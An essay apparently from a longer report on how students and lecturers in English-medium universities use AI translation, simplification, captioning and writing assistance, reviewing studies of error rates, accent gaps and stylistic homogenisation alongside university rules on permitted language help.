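Students translate their course material whether or not the university gives them a tool for it. *Understanding the Use of Language Technologies by EMI Chinese Speaking Learners* (Liu, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Chinese-speaking students at UCLouvain, a mainly French-speaking Belgian university that also teaches in English. All 20 used generative AI, 19 used machine translation, 17 used apps that transcribe speech, and only 2 used online dictionaries. Liu recruited the students through one WeChat group, so the shares are rough. They still suggest that a university without a translation policy leaves students to choose their own tools and catch errors in translations they need because the original is hard to read.

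### Translating a set text

To translate a reading, a student pastes it into a chatbot or uploads it to a service such as DeepL. Older systems translated one sentence at a time. Language models process much longer passages, so they can keep a term or pronoun consistent across pages, and they accept instructions about vocabulary or tone. Translation saves time, since the average Chinese undergraduate in the British study took an hour to read an 8,000-word article once in English. But the student sees less of the English that the exam will use, and errors are hard to notice because a translation can read smoothly even where it is wrong.

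The best evidence on quality comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers test systems on new texts. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) asked professional annotators to mark errors in the output of systems covering 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of them, and human translations were in the top group in only 6. These results overturn a 2018 finding by Samuel Läubli and colleagues that raters still preferred human translations when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. Universities could reasonably treat machine output as second best then, but they can no longer safely assume this for widely spoken languages.

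Even the best translation available can contain many errors. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people check one system's translations of the WMT texts from 2024 and 2026. They work for Cohere, which develops translation models, and describe the system as strong but weaker than Cohere's newest. The table gives the rounded share of passages with at least one major error, meaning one that seriously changes the sense or makes the text hard to use. Results are sorted from worst to best on the 2026 texts.

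| Language of the translation | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23% | 37% |
| Arabic | 20% | 35% |
| Mexican Spanish | 14% | 35% |
| Japanese | 15% | 29% |
| Korean | 30% | 19% |
| Simplified Chinese | 14% | 18% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 7% | 18% |
| French | 8% | 14% |
| Italian | 12% | 12% |
| Average | 16% | 24% |

The 2026 texts are harder, which explains most of the rise. The ranking of languages probably means little, because the annotators changed between the two years and German did worse than Korean on the 2026 texts despite having far more training text. The overall error rate is more informative. At the lower rate, an article of 80 passages would contain about 13 with a major error. The error rate for textbook prose might be higher or lower than for the WMT texts, which include news, social media posts and transcribed speech.

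Long texts are a separate problem. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere asked systems to translate about 9,900 English words in a single request, DeepL scored 56.5 on an automatic measure, Cohere's new model scored 48.9, and most of the others scored between 19 and 33. All of them scored near 80 on the same measure in a different test that supplied the text in short pieces. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which compares the translation with a reference translation one passage at a time, so one merged or missing paragraph can lower the scores of those after it. But a missing paragraph is also a serious fault in an assigned reading. It is safer to translate a chapter section by section and then check that both versions have the same number of paragraphs.

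Translations into smaller languages can come out in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to select the best version of each. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected versions as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms because the program confuses Indonesian with Malay. The flagged versions included 54 of the 198 Kazakh translations, 51 of which were in Russian, and 63 of the 198 Belarusian translations, all in Ukrainian or Russian. Adding a penalty for the wrong language reduced the total to zero.

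A Kazakh student would recognise Russian at once and might well be able to read it, but a university that had promised material in Kazakh would not have provided it. Some suppliers attach quality scores to translations, and a translation can score well for fluency even when it is in the wrong language. When people judged the versions selected by score, they rated those that did not come from a leading model up to 17 points lower, on a scale of 100, than the strongest systems. A university is better off choosing a good model than using scores to choose among the outputs of several weaker ones.

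Translation can also require specifying a gender that the English leaves open. "The surgeon" can be anyone, but Spanish normally requires *el cirujano* or *la cirujana*. In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues tested six systems, translating into eight languages, on sentences where a pronoun showed the person's gender, such as one in which a doctor asks a nurse "to help her". All six made more mistakes when the person's gender did not match the stereotype for the job. Kocmi and colleagues noted progress on inclusive language in 2025, but the leading systems still had trouble with gender in particular language pairs. In a case study for medical or law students, such an error changes the facts.

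### Simplifying the English

A model can also rewrite a reading in easier English, which keeps the student in the language of the course. *Reflections on Using ChatGPT to Adjust the Difficulty of EMI Reading Materials* (Nguyen, 2026) follows five lecturers, including Nguyen, through one semester of a compulsory international relations theory course in Hanoi. Most of their third-year students had intermediate English, around B1 on the European scale from A1 to C2. The lecturers asked ChatGPT for versions at that level, two or three versions of the same passage, glossaries and quiz questions. Simplifying a chapter had previously taken them a week, and ChatGPT gave them a first draft in minutes.

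One passage explained how states lost the power to act "with impunity" under the cover of sovereignty. The original had a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 14.6, roughly university level. ChatGPT's two simpler versions scored 12.5 and 5.8, the second suitable for an eleven-year-old. The formula uses only words per sentence and syllables per word, so it does not measure whether meaning is lost. Both simpler versions dropped the words "sovereignty" and "immunity", which any student of international relations will need.

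Other passages lost an argument when ChatGPT simplified them. It reduced offensive realism, in which states seek as much power as they can get, and defensive realism, in which they seek enough for security, to the single idea that states act to protect themselves. In a passage on constructivism, it wrote that countries follow rules because they think it is right. The theory is about shared norms, so a lecturer had to correct the text by hand. None of the five lecturers specialised in international relations, and one admitted to sometimes being unsure whether a simplified version was still accurate. Many EMI programmes, like this university's, assign lecturers based on their English. These lecturers are the most likely to want the tool, but they are also the least able to check its output.

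The lecturers noticed that groups with the simpler versions talked more in discussion. They did not test comprehension, but older experiments did. In 1994, Yasukata Yano and colleagues gave each of 483 Japanese university students a set of passages in original, simplified or elaborated form. Elaboration keeps the difficult words and adds explanations around them. The students who read simplified passages scored highest on comprehension, but not significantly higher than those who read elaborated ones.

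That result should carry over to AI because it concerns readers, not software. It also suggests that a lecturer would do better to ask the model to keep every technical term and explain each one where it first appears than to ask it to "make this simpler". For example, some of the Hanoi students took "anarchical system" to mean chaos. An elaborated version would keep the phrase and add that it means a system with no government above the states. The passage would be longer, but students would still learn the term they will have to use.

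### Captioning or interpreting a lecture live

Live captioning uses speech recognition to turn the lecturer's voice into text, and live interpretation then translates that text. The system has to start translating before the sentence ends, which is difficult with a language like German, where the verb may come last. Waiting longer reduces mistakes but puts the captions further behind the slides. Speech recognition errors also carry over into the translation. In the 2025 WMT tests, transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, and Kocmi and colleagues thought recognition errors were the likely reason. The organisers had transcribed YouTube clips, including lectures, with OpenAI's Whisper, and had to use an older version because the newer one invented text.

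Researchers usually measure speech recognition accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The measure gives every word the same weight. If a lecturer says "the null hypothesis is not rejected" and the caption has "now" instead of "not", the error rate for the sentence is one in six, or 17%. The rate would be the same if the caption had "hypotheses" instead of "hypothesis", an error that would not mislead students.

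Speech recognition has long worked less well for some speakers than for others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large American companies and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In 2023, Ramon Sanabria and colleagues at Edinburgh recorded nearly 40 hours of video calls between friends with a wide range of first- and second-language accents. The best system got 19.7% of the words wrong, compared with 2.7% on clear American English read aloud. Much of that difference arises because casual conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud, but all the systems did worse on Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan speakers.

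In the study closest to a university setting, Anand Kumar Rai and colleagues (2024) compared automatic captions with transcripts for about 9,800 technical lectures in English on NPTEL, an Indian platform for online courses. The accuracy of both YouTube's captions and Whisper varied with the subject and with the lecturer's home region, gender, age and speed of speech, but not with the lecturer's caste.

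Newer recognisers make fewer errors, so these figures are probably too high for 2026, but a gap between accents is unlikely to have vanished. Its effects depend on the campus. Where most lecturers teach in a second language, the students of the lecturer with the strongest accent get the worst captions, and they need captions most. Where most lecturers are native speakers, the errors affect students who ask questions. Classmates following the captions may misjudge a student whose sensible question appears muddled.

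Captions also demand fast reading. The Chinese undergraduates in the British study read English silently at 133 words a minute, slightly slower than the captions would appear for a lecturer speaking at 140. Those students could keep up with the captions only by ignoring the slides. Captions in their first language would be quicker to read, and a transcript after the lecture would remove the time pressure. In 2013, Maribel Montero Perez and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that captions on videos clearly helped language learners understand what they heard and pick up vocabulary. However, that work predates today's automatic captions, and students can pause a recorded video but not a live lecture.

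Before paying for a captioning service, a university can test the software on ten-minute recordings of several lecturers, made with their consent, and have someone correct the transcripts. The number of course terms the software got wrong will be more useful than the overall error rate. Many services accept a list of expected words, so lecturers can supply the terms from their slides in advance.

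### Explaining terms in two languages

A student who reads in English may need help with only a dozen words. For each one, a chatbot can give an equivalent in the student's first language, a plain definition and an example alongside the English term. This option reduces exposure to English the least and is the easiest to check. However, a model will supply an equivalent even when no established one exists.

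*Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) reviews small studies of this problem, and their results differ by language. One found ChatGPT-4 highly accurate at proposing key terms in Spanish. In another, several models invented German terms and confused regional variants. Such confusion can matter even in a language as large as Mandarin. Software is *ruǎnjiàn* in mainland China and *ruǎntǐ* in Taiwan, so a student from Taipei may reasonably object to a glossary that offers only the first.

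Some invented terms are literal translations from English. Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, compiled 3,300 pairs of English and Turkish sentences from mathematics, physics and computer science. In one example, a translation of the networking term "three-way handshake" used the Turkish word for a road for "way", while the expert term uses the word for a direction. They then gave models the expert's term and asked them to correct the sentence. The best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced exactly the right form 40% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The models mostly went back to the term they would have used anyway.

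Results for larger languages are much better. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a fairly small translation model with a glossary got 94.2% of the terms right, 2.2 points below the human translation. The Turkish test was harder because it included only terms that the first translation had got wrong, and it required the correct ending as well as the correct word. The WMT task organisers (2026) still consider scientific and legal texts far from solved, partly because a system that sticks closely to a glossary tends to produce worse prose. Gebeşce and colleagues saw the same trade-off. With the same underlying model, a system that imposed glossary terms as fixed rules scored 36 for closeness to the expert's sentence, while one that reasoned about where each term fitted scored 58.

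Glossaries work much better with some translation tools than with others. In the Cohere tests, which covered translation into and out of large languages, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 used the prescribed term 92% of the time, and most other language models did so over 80% of the time. DeepL used it 48% of the time and Google Translate 38%. Both companies sell separate glossary functions that may work better than these results suggest, but a student who pastes a glossary into the ordinary translation window will probably gain little from it.

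### Measured comprehension and reported satisfaction

Few studies have tested whether translation or simplification helps students understand a course. Liu summarises a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned about 60 undergraduates learning English to work with or without machine translation. The translation group did better on vocabulary and reading comprehension but had a higher cognitive load. This was a language course, so the results may not apply to subjects such as economics or anatomy.

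For *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, Qiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) searched for research on international dental students. Only one of the 36 studies and other sources they included looked at a multilingual group of dental students using an AI language tool. That study's 35 students improved their comprehension scores by 5.7 points. None of the 36 measured whether students remembered anything later.

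In *Mediating Language Acquisition and Intercultural Growth*, Yoshikubo and Trovato compared two groups of engineering students taking a history course in English in Japan. The 2022 group had 22 students and no AI materials. The 2025 group had slides in advanced English with short AI-written audio summaries at an upper-intermediate level, and 18 of its students provided complete data. The vocabulary in both groups' essays improved significantly over the semester, so the study gives little evidence that the summaries helped. Yoshikubo and Trovato acknowledge that the 2025 students could also have used ChatGPT on their essays. They did not test students' knowledge of history.

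Student satisfaction is much better documented. Most of the 15 students who answered Yoshikubo and Trovato's survey found the materials helpful, though they rated the slides above the audio and mostly preferred their instructor's voice to a synthetic one. Kikuchi (2024), in *Transforming English Medium Instruction (EMI)*, used 142 questionnaires and 24 interviews from a media course taught in English in Japan and reported that AI tools helped with comprehension and engagement. Students in Hanoi said that AI-written questions made reading "less scary". These reports matter because a student who is less afraid of a text is more likely to open it. But they cannot reveal errors. A Hanoi student who read the false claim that all realists think states act to protect themselves would have found it clear and had no reason to complain.

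### Checking a translated reading

If a lecturer uses AI to translate an 8,000-word article into Vietnamese for students, a bilingual reader who knows the subject, such as a doctoral student, needs to check the translation. The university should pay for that work.

The lecturer lists 20 terms that students must get right, including ordinary words with a special meaning, such as "significance" in statistics. A Vietnamese-speaking reader supplies the accepted translation of each term, or notes that specialists use the English word. The AI tool then receives the article, the list, and an instruction to put the English term in brackets at first use. The reader checks every occurrence of the terms in the translation. If the 20 terms occur 62 times and the translation uses the agreed word 57 times, the success rate is 92%. The five failures matter more if they all involve the same term, because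 students will then learn that concept under the wrong name.

Next, the reader compares the two versions and counts only the errors that would lead a student to a wrong answer, not clumsy sentences. Such errors include a missing "not", "if" in place of "only if", a cause turned into an effect, or a woman turned into a man. Checking a sample saves time but can miss serious errors. If 9 of the article's 80 passages contained such an error, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. When an exam depends on the text, the reader should check all of it.

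Translating the Vietnamese back into English hides the errors described above from a lecturer who does not speak the language, because a term copied word for word from English turns back into perfect English. Automatic scores cannot replace human judgment either. In 2025, one system ranked first on these scores in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower.

Correcting a machine draft is probably a better use of the reader's time than translating from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks human-corrected machine drafts first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for unaided human translations. The ranking is automatic, so it is only suggestive. Students in every later year can also use the corrected version, which spreads the effort across more people.

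### Whether to translate more or teach less in English

Supporters of translation treat it as part of a right to learn in one's strongest language. UNESCO experts took that position for schoolchildren in 1953, and South Africa, under a policy in force since 2022, asks its universities to develop African languages for scholarship. For adults, the best evidence is the Swedish experiment, in which participants did much better on a programming course in Swedish than on the same course in English. A machine translation with mistakes would probably provide only part of that benefit. A checked translation is also an inexpensive way to give learners the compensation that Van Parijs argues they deserve.

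However, many lecturers fear that students who read translations will stop learning English. Three of the five lecturers in Hanoi warned about making texts too easy, and some students there had begun to read ChatGPT's summaries instead of the textbook. This fear is reasonable, since students learn much of their academic vocabulary by reading.

But untranslated reading did little for the English of students who had no other help with it. The Chinese master's students whom Trenkic and Warmington tested, years before ChatGPT, read no faster after about eight months in Britain than when they arrived. A university that withholds translations for the sake of students' English should therefore teach them English in some other way, such as a course for credit. Unlike a summary, a translation printed beside the original also keeps the English in view.

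The third position is that good translation removes the reason for teaching in English. If software can interpret a lecture, a professor in Karlsruhe can speak German while foreign students read captions. Since 2012, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has offered automatic live translation of German lectures into English. In 2016, Markus Müller and colleagues, who worked on the system, reported from a user study that it had become good enough to support students, though not as good as human interpreters. The Universitat Politècnica de València has produced automatic transcripts and translations of its recorded lectures with tools from transLectures, a European project that ran from 2011 to 2014.

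India has gone furthest with written material. In 2021, IIT Bombay, an engineering university that teaches in English, launched Project Udaan to translate engineering textbooks into Hindi and other Indian languages using AI and human editors. In January 2024, the education ministry told universities to make study material for every course available in Indian languages within three years.

These cases show that a university can teach a lecture course in the local language and still admit students who don't speak it. They are weaker evidence about seminars and laboratories, where students have to interrupt, joke and argue, and where captions that arrive a few seconds late leave a student answering the previous point. In Milan or Maastricht, switching from English to Italian or Dutch with captions would also shift the disadvantage from local students to students from abroad, who would have to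 deal with every recognition error and may have chosen the programme because it was in English. And it would give up the shared language in which Van Parijs wants students from many countries to argue with each other. The switch looks reasonable for a large first-year lecture course with mostly local students, but not for an international master's programme of 25 people.

In Leeds or Melbourne, nobody proposes to teach in another language, so the practical question is how much to translate. The answer depends largely on the exam. If the exam is in English, a student who has read everything in Vietnamese will first see the English terms there. The university can prevent this by keeping the English terms in every translated reading, or by printing the exam questions in both languages, using the glossary and bilingual reader it already has.

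## Deciding what help with writing to allow

Students may understand a reading in any language, but they usually have to write about it in English. Chatbots, translation services and writing assistants such as Grammarly will do as much of that writing as students ask for, from fixing a verb to producing the whole essay. Most universities allow minor corrections but don't accept a fully generated essay unless the student acknowledges it. The hard decisions concern the help in between, where second-language students have the most to gain.

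### Five kinds of help, applied to one paragraph

Suppose a student from a farming town in Vietnam writes this in an essay on small loans:

> In my hometown many farmer do not believe the bank, so they keep money in gold. I think this is maybe one reason why the microcredit programme was not so success there. But the report of the bank talk only about low education.

The example is fictional, and a real model's output would vary from one request to the next. The lightest help is to correct the errors:

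> In my hometown, many farmers do not trust the bank, so they keep their money in gold. I think this may be one reason why the microcredit programme was not very successful there. But the bank's report talks only about low education.

The model's version keeps the student's argument, order of ideas and voice, but its wording in one place is a guess at the student's meaning. Farmers who "do not believe the bank" may doubt what it tells them about the loans, while farmers who "do not trust the bank" may fear for their savings, and only the student knows which is right.

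Rephrasing goes further. If the student asks for something "more academic", the result might be:

> Many farmers in rural communities hold their savings in gold because they have limited trust in formal financial institutions. This was a key reason for the microcredit programme's limited success, which the bank's report wrongly attributes to low levels of education.

The student asked for a change of tone, but the revision also changed the argument. It turned an observation about one town into a general statement that needs a source, "maybe one reason" into "a key factor", and a complaint that the report left something out into a claim that the report is wrong. It also removed the word "I".

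The student could instead write the paragraph in Vietnamese, where it is easier to say more, and have software translate it:

> In my hometown, many farmers are wary of the bank because they remember families who lost their land after one bad harvest. They would rather keep their savings in gold. I suspect this is one reason the microcredit programme did so poorly there, though the bank's report mentions only low levels of education.

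This version gives a reason for the distrust, one the student had not managed to put into English. The student supplied the claims and the caution but wrote almost none of the English.

Restructuring can keep many of the student's words while rearranging the ideas:

> The bank's report blames low education for the failure of the microcredit programme. However, distrust of banks is a better explanation. In my hometown, for example, many farmers keep their money in gold.

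The student had given distrust as a reason in addition to education. Here the two are competing explanations, and the hometown, which was the source of the idea, has become an example supporting it.

The heaviest help is drafting, where the student gives only the topic:

> Microcredit programmes often fall short in rural areas for several connected reasons, including low financial literacy, cultural attitudes to saving and limited trust in institutions. These barriers need to be addressed together.

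The town and the gold have disappeared, and the explanation that the student doubted now comes first.

The amount of English a tool supplies is a poor measure of how much of the student's thinking remains. Translation can leave the argument intact even though it replaces nearly every word, while rephrasing and restructuring can change the argument and still keep much of the vocabulary.

### Evidence that AI makes writing more alike

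Models alter real essays in much the same way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses 86 essays, collected in 2021 before ChatGPT, that people wrote and then revised after expert feedback. When models edited the same first drafts, they changed the style and argument throughout, far more than the writers had. Every model moved the essays in the same direction, towards a kind of text none of the human writers had produced.

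Instructing a model to preserve the writer's voice only partly works. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracked 13 features of style in personal narratives rewritten by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, whether asked to "improve" or "rewrite" the text. The average shift ranged from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations, depending on the model, and statisticians usually call 0.8 large. Adding the instruction to preserve voice made the shifts smaller but mostly left their direction unchanged.

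The same drift is visible in work that students hand in. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* (2025) describes an analysis of 4,820 reports, totalling 17 million words, that psychology undergraduates submitted over ten years. After 2022, the writing became more formal, more varied in vocabulary and more positive in tone, whatever the reports were about. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite reports from before its release, the writing changed in similar ways. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common until 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. The researchers suspect that students had begun to remove them, though newer models may also use them less.

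Marks and examiners' comments did not change over the period. If polished English alone earned higher marks, average marks should have risen, so this is some evidence against the fear that language help raises grades. The evidence is weak because departments often keep their mark distributions steady from year to year. The analysis also compares whole cohorts without separating students by first language, so a loss for others could hide a gain for second-language students.

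Only an experiment can show how the tools affect writers from different backgrounds. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

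With AI suggestions, the Indian and American pieces became more alike. Their similarity score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both shifts were small. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. It was right 91% of the time for pieces written without AI and 84% for those written with it. On the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time.

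Better grammar does not explain this, because suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues give examples of what else changed. Without AI, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps, while a piece written with AI focused on family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Another piece written without AI described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while its AI-assisted counterpart described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices".

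These were short personal pieces, and a chemistry report contains less of this kind of detail to lose. Suggestions that appear while someone is still deciding what to write also probably affect content more than corrections to a finished draft. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants who had AI suggestions chose sushi, while none of those without them did. But three people are too few to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

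The largest study is of researchers, whose incentives resemble those of graduate students. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author based in a country where English is not the main language. They measured how closely each title and abstract resembled those of American papers from the same field and year. They treated a paper as AI-assisted if it contained a word (possibly "delve", for example) whose use in the field had at least quadrupled since 2021. They then compared papers with and without such words in the same journal and year.

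The AI-assisted papers moved closer to the American benchmark by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to 2022, a small shift of roughly a tenth of the ordinary variation between papers. It was largest for teams from a single country whose language is distant from English, and for papers in less prestigious journals. The shift also appeared when Filimonovic and colleagues removed the American papers that seemed AI-assisted, so it does not depend on both groups using the same tool. A stricter test that required two telltale words instead of one found a smaller shift, and only in 2024. The measure also mixes style with topic, although comparing papers within a journal should mostly fix this.

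Making a text more like American papers does not necessarily make it easier to read. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 823,798 abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics from 2014 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the vocabulary became richer and the sentences simpler, but the abstracts had fewer connecting words and were harder to read. The study also found that authors with weaker English were more likely to use AI. Its data include only the first year of ChatGPT, so later models may have done better.

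### How second-language students use the tools

Students who write in a second language seem to want help mainly with their sentences. Participants in *ChatGPT as an automated writing evaluation tool* (Ding, Zou and Kohnke, 2025) especially valued ChatGPT for correcting grammar and enriching vocabulary.

The most detailed record of what such students do is *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026), from Boston University. The researchers taught six sections of an introductory writing course and gave every student a paid ChatGPT subscription. Students could submit work that was up to half AI-generated if they put the AI-generated text in blue. Afterwards, 50 of the 89 students let the researchers analyse their papers, and 34 shared their chat logs. Thirteen of the 50 were second-language students.

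| | Second-language students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated share of the words in their papers | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Students whose papers had no AI-generated text | 9 of 13 | 18 of 37 |
| Share of AI-generated words that came as whole paragraphs | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of AI-generated text that summarised a source | 2.2% | 37.4% |
| Prompts asking ChatGPT to revise text | 27% | 13.1% |
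| Prompts asking for an explanation | 4.8% | 34.1% |

The first row contradicts the common belief that second-language students lean on AI more than others. But students did not have to use blue for small changes to grammar or style, or for their own sentences that ChatGPT had helped to revise. Second-language students asked for about twice as much revision, so some of the help they relied on most would not appear in the 5.2%, and they may have used AI as much overall as their classmates did.

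The numbers are small and come from volunteers in classes that advertised their experiments with AI. The revision figures are also inconsistent with the 24.5% reported for all prompts together, so "about twice" is a rough estimate. The difference in requests for explanation is large enough to take more seriously. Madsen Hardy and colleagues suggest that teachers might show second-language students how to use AI to understand a text. That would be worth trying, because these students take much longer to read.

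Students guided by instructors used little AI text, but many writers in another setting let the chatbot lead. *Exploring How EFL Students Talk To and Through AI to Develop Texts* (2026) analysed screen recordings of 44 secondary pupils in Hong Kong writing in English with chatbots. The AI did most to shape the text in 52% of cases, and the pupil did in 25%. The two groups' scores for content, language and organisation did not differ significantly, but with so few pupils the study could have detected only a large difference. The pupils were also schoolchildren, so comparing them with the Boston students gives little evidence about the effect of instruction.

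### Relief from a burden, or pressure to sound alike

Christian Rutzer, one of the Basel economists, sees the change in research papers mainly as relief for people who write in a second language. He told Science|Business that they are at a disadvantage because readers judge a paper's writing as well as its content. A policy that punished AI use would therefore do the most harm to the people who most need it. Van Parijs's case for compensating learners supports the same conclusion, since a cheap tool can offset some of what they spend on study and editors' fees.

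The Basel results fit this view, because the papers changed most where authors were least likely to have an English-speaking colleague or a professional editor. But resembling an American paper relieves a burden only if it saves the writer time or leads readers to judge the work more fairly. Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions did save time, with Indians finishing 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be chance. However, the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and had to alter suggestions in more tasks. The Warwick marks show no sign of fairer judgement, though an average across all students might hide it.

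Other scholars see the same help as pressure to write one kind of English. *Linguistic Justice in the Age of GenAI*, advice from Queen's University in Canada to its teachers, warns that students may come to find machine-written language more credible than their own. It recommends encouraging students to use their own varieties of English, and describing a phrase's effect on the reader instead of calling it "awkward". This advice is close to Flores and Rosa's argument that the fault often lies with the listener.

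The experiment with Indian and American writers supports the worry. It also shows that the pressure affects speakers of the dominant variety, since suggestions made the writing within each group more alike by about the same amount. But second-language writers and speakers of other Englishes start further from the style everyone is converging on.

The Queen's advice is harder to apply to learner English. A student who writes "many farmer" is not using a variety with rules of its own, and would probably want the missing "s" added. Students who are encouraged to hand in unedited English may also lose marks when the next marker hasn't read the advice. A department that wants to protect linguistic variety has to change how it marks before telling students that they can write differently.

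In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues), a dialogue convened by Kingsley Ugwuanyi, five sociolinguists reach a mixed verdict. Iker Erdocia accepts that AI can help multilingual researchers who have little other support, but is agnostic about whether it makes publishing more democratic. Erdocia, whose first language is Spanish, lives in Ireland, where people "avail of" a service. Writing assistants keep changing the phrase to "avail themselves of", and so do human reviewers. This suggests that banning AI would remove only one source of pressure to follow the standard.

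The dialogue also shows why students cannot solve the problem by asking a chatbot to write in their own variety of English. When Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it returned something close to Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language and unusable in an essay. Esther Airemionkhale got the same result from another chatbot. Christian Mair found that models could not keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. These were single trials on models that have since been replaced, but the results are consistent with larger tests, which found that models default to American English.

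Airemionkhale, a doctoral student who rarely uses AI to write, now avoids "delve" and "underscore" for fear of sounding like a machine. The tools can thus limit the word choices even of people who rarely use them. Kuteeva, who edits a journal, cautions anyone who treats correct English as the goal that editors now receive more manuscripts in what looks like correct English, but that the research in them is no better.

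Özgür Çelik, who teaches English in Turkey, argues in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies* (2026) that both sides should instead be asking what second-language writers learn. Language tests for admission set a minimum, and students keep learning English throughout their degree. If they have AI write for them, they may harm that learning, and also their marks where English is part of the assessment. Çelik regards this as a problem for teaching, not for discipline.

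This view explains why the same help can be reasonable in one course and harmful in another. It is also the view with the least direct evidence, because none of these studies tested whether students who had used AI then wrote better or worse without it. We also can't assume that writing without help is enough to teach English, since the students Trenkic and Warmington tested improved little in reading over eight months in Britain.

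### What universities permit

Rules on language help vary. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Using generative AI in your studies* (2026), revised in October, lists using an AI translator to turn assessed work into English as misconduct, because English is the language of assessment. Using other AI-generated text is misconduct if the student does not acknowledge it, and individual courses can add restrictions.

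Under the University of York's *Student guidance on using AI and translation tools* (2023), students may translate a word or phrase, but translating a whole sentence or more risks "false authorship". The University of Huddersfield's *Human And Computer Proof Reading Policy* allows proofreading by a person or software, and limited use of translation tools.

The University of Melbourne's *Translation and editing tools* gives staff three example cases. In the second, a student asks software to make a finished essay sound more "scholarly". This is misconduct if it gives the student an unfair advantage, which it may do if communication is part of what the course teaches.

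| | Correcting errors | Rephrasing | Translating one's own draft | AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | No university-wide rule | No university-wide rule | Misconduct | Misconduct unless acknowledged |
| York | Software may fix typing errors, but should only point out poor grammar | Automatic paraphrasing risks false authorship | Words and phrases only | Misconduct unless the assignment allows it |
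| Melbourne | Acceptable if acknowledged, within editing limits and without gaining marks | Misconduct if it gives an unfair advantage | Misconduct | Misconduct unless acknowledged |
| Boston writing classes | Allowed, unmarked | Allowed, unmarked | No stated rule | Up to half, in blue |

Other rules leave the decision to each course. The University of Birmingham's *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work* requires that submitted work reflect the student's own thought and writing, with exceptions in some modules. At the University of Cambridge, the engineering department's rules for 2026–27 require students to declare all use of generative AI unless the assignment states otherwise, and a language exercise may ban translation and grammar checking. Individual lecturers can be much stricter. According to *Prompt and Circumstance*, an article in the student magazine *Brown Political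 Review*, 79% of syllabi at Brown University in the United States ban AI for drafting and revising essays.

Edinburgh and Melbourne are stricter about translation than about other kinds of help, although translation best preserved the student's argument in the microcredit example. They object that the English is no longer the student's own. This is a sound objection where the course assesses English, and employers may also expect graduates of an English-speaking university to be able to write in English. It is less convincing in a course where students are allowed to use software to rework clumsy English sentences, since their English isn't entirely their own either. A ban on translation is also nearly impossible to enforce on work done at home, so it mainly affects students who choose to follow it.

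York's guidance has a different problem. Under it, work that is "consistently grammatically flawless and highly cohesive" may suggest false authorship, depending on the student, and especially if the student cannot produce anything similar without tools. Comparing supervised and unsupervised work is reasonable, but a lecturer who finds good English suspicious only in some students is doing what Flores and Rosa describe. Detectors may also flag even light editing. Huddersfield avoids another unfairness by treating human and computer proofreading equally. If a university bans the software but permits paid proofreaders, students who can afford one still get help.

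### Writing a rule that separates language from content

Çelik objects to the very common rule that students may use AI for brainstorming but not for generating text. The rule puts second-language students at a disadvantage, though it seems neutral, because it forbids the help they need while permitting the help a native speaker is likely to want. The reverse rule, allowing help with English but not with ideas, fits a course that does not set out to teach English, but a course in academic writing or translation that adopted it would be assessing the software.

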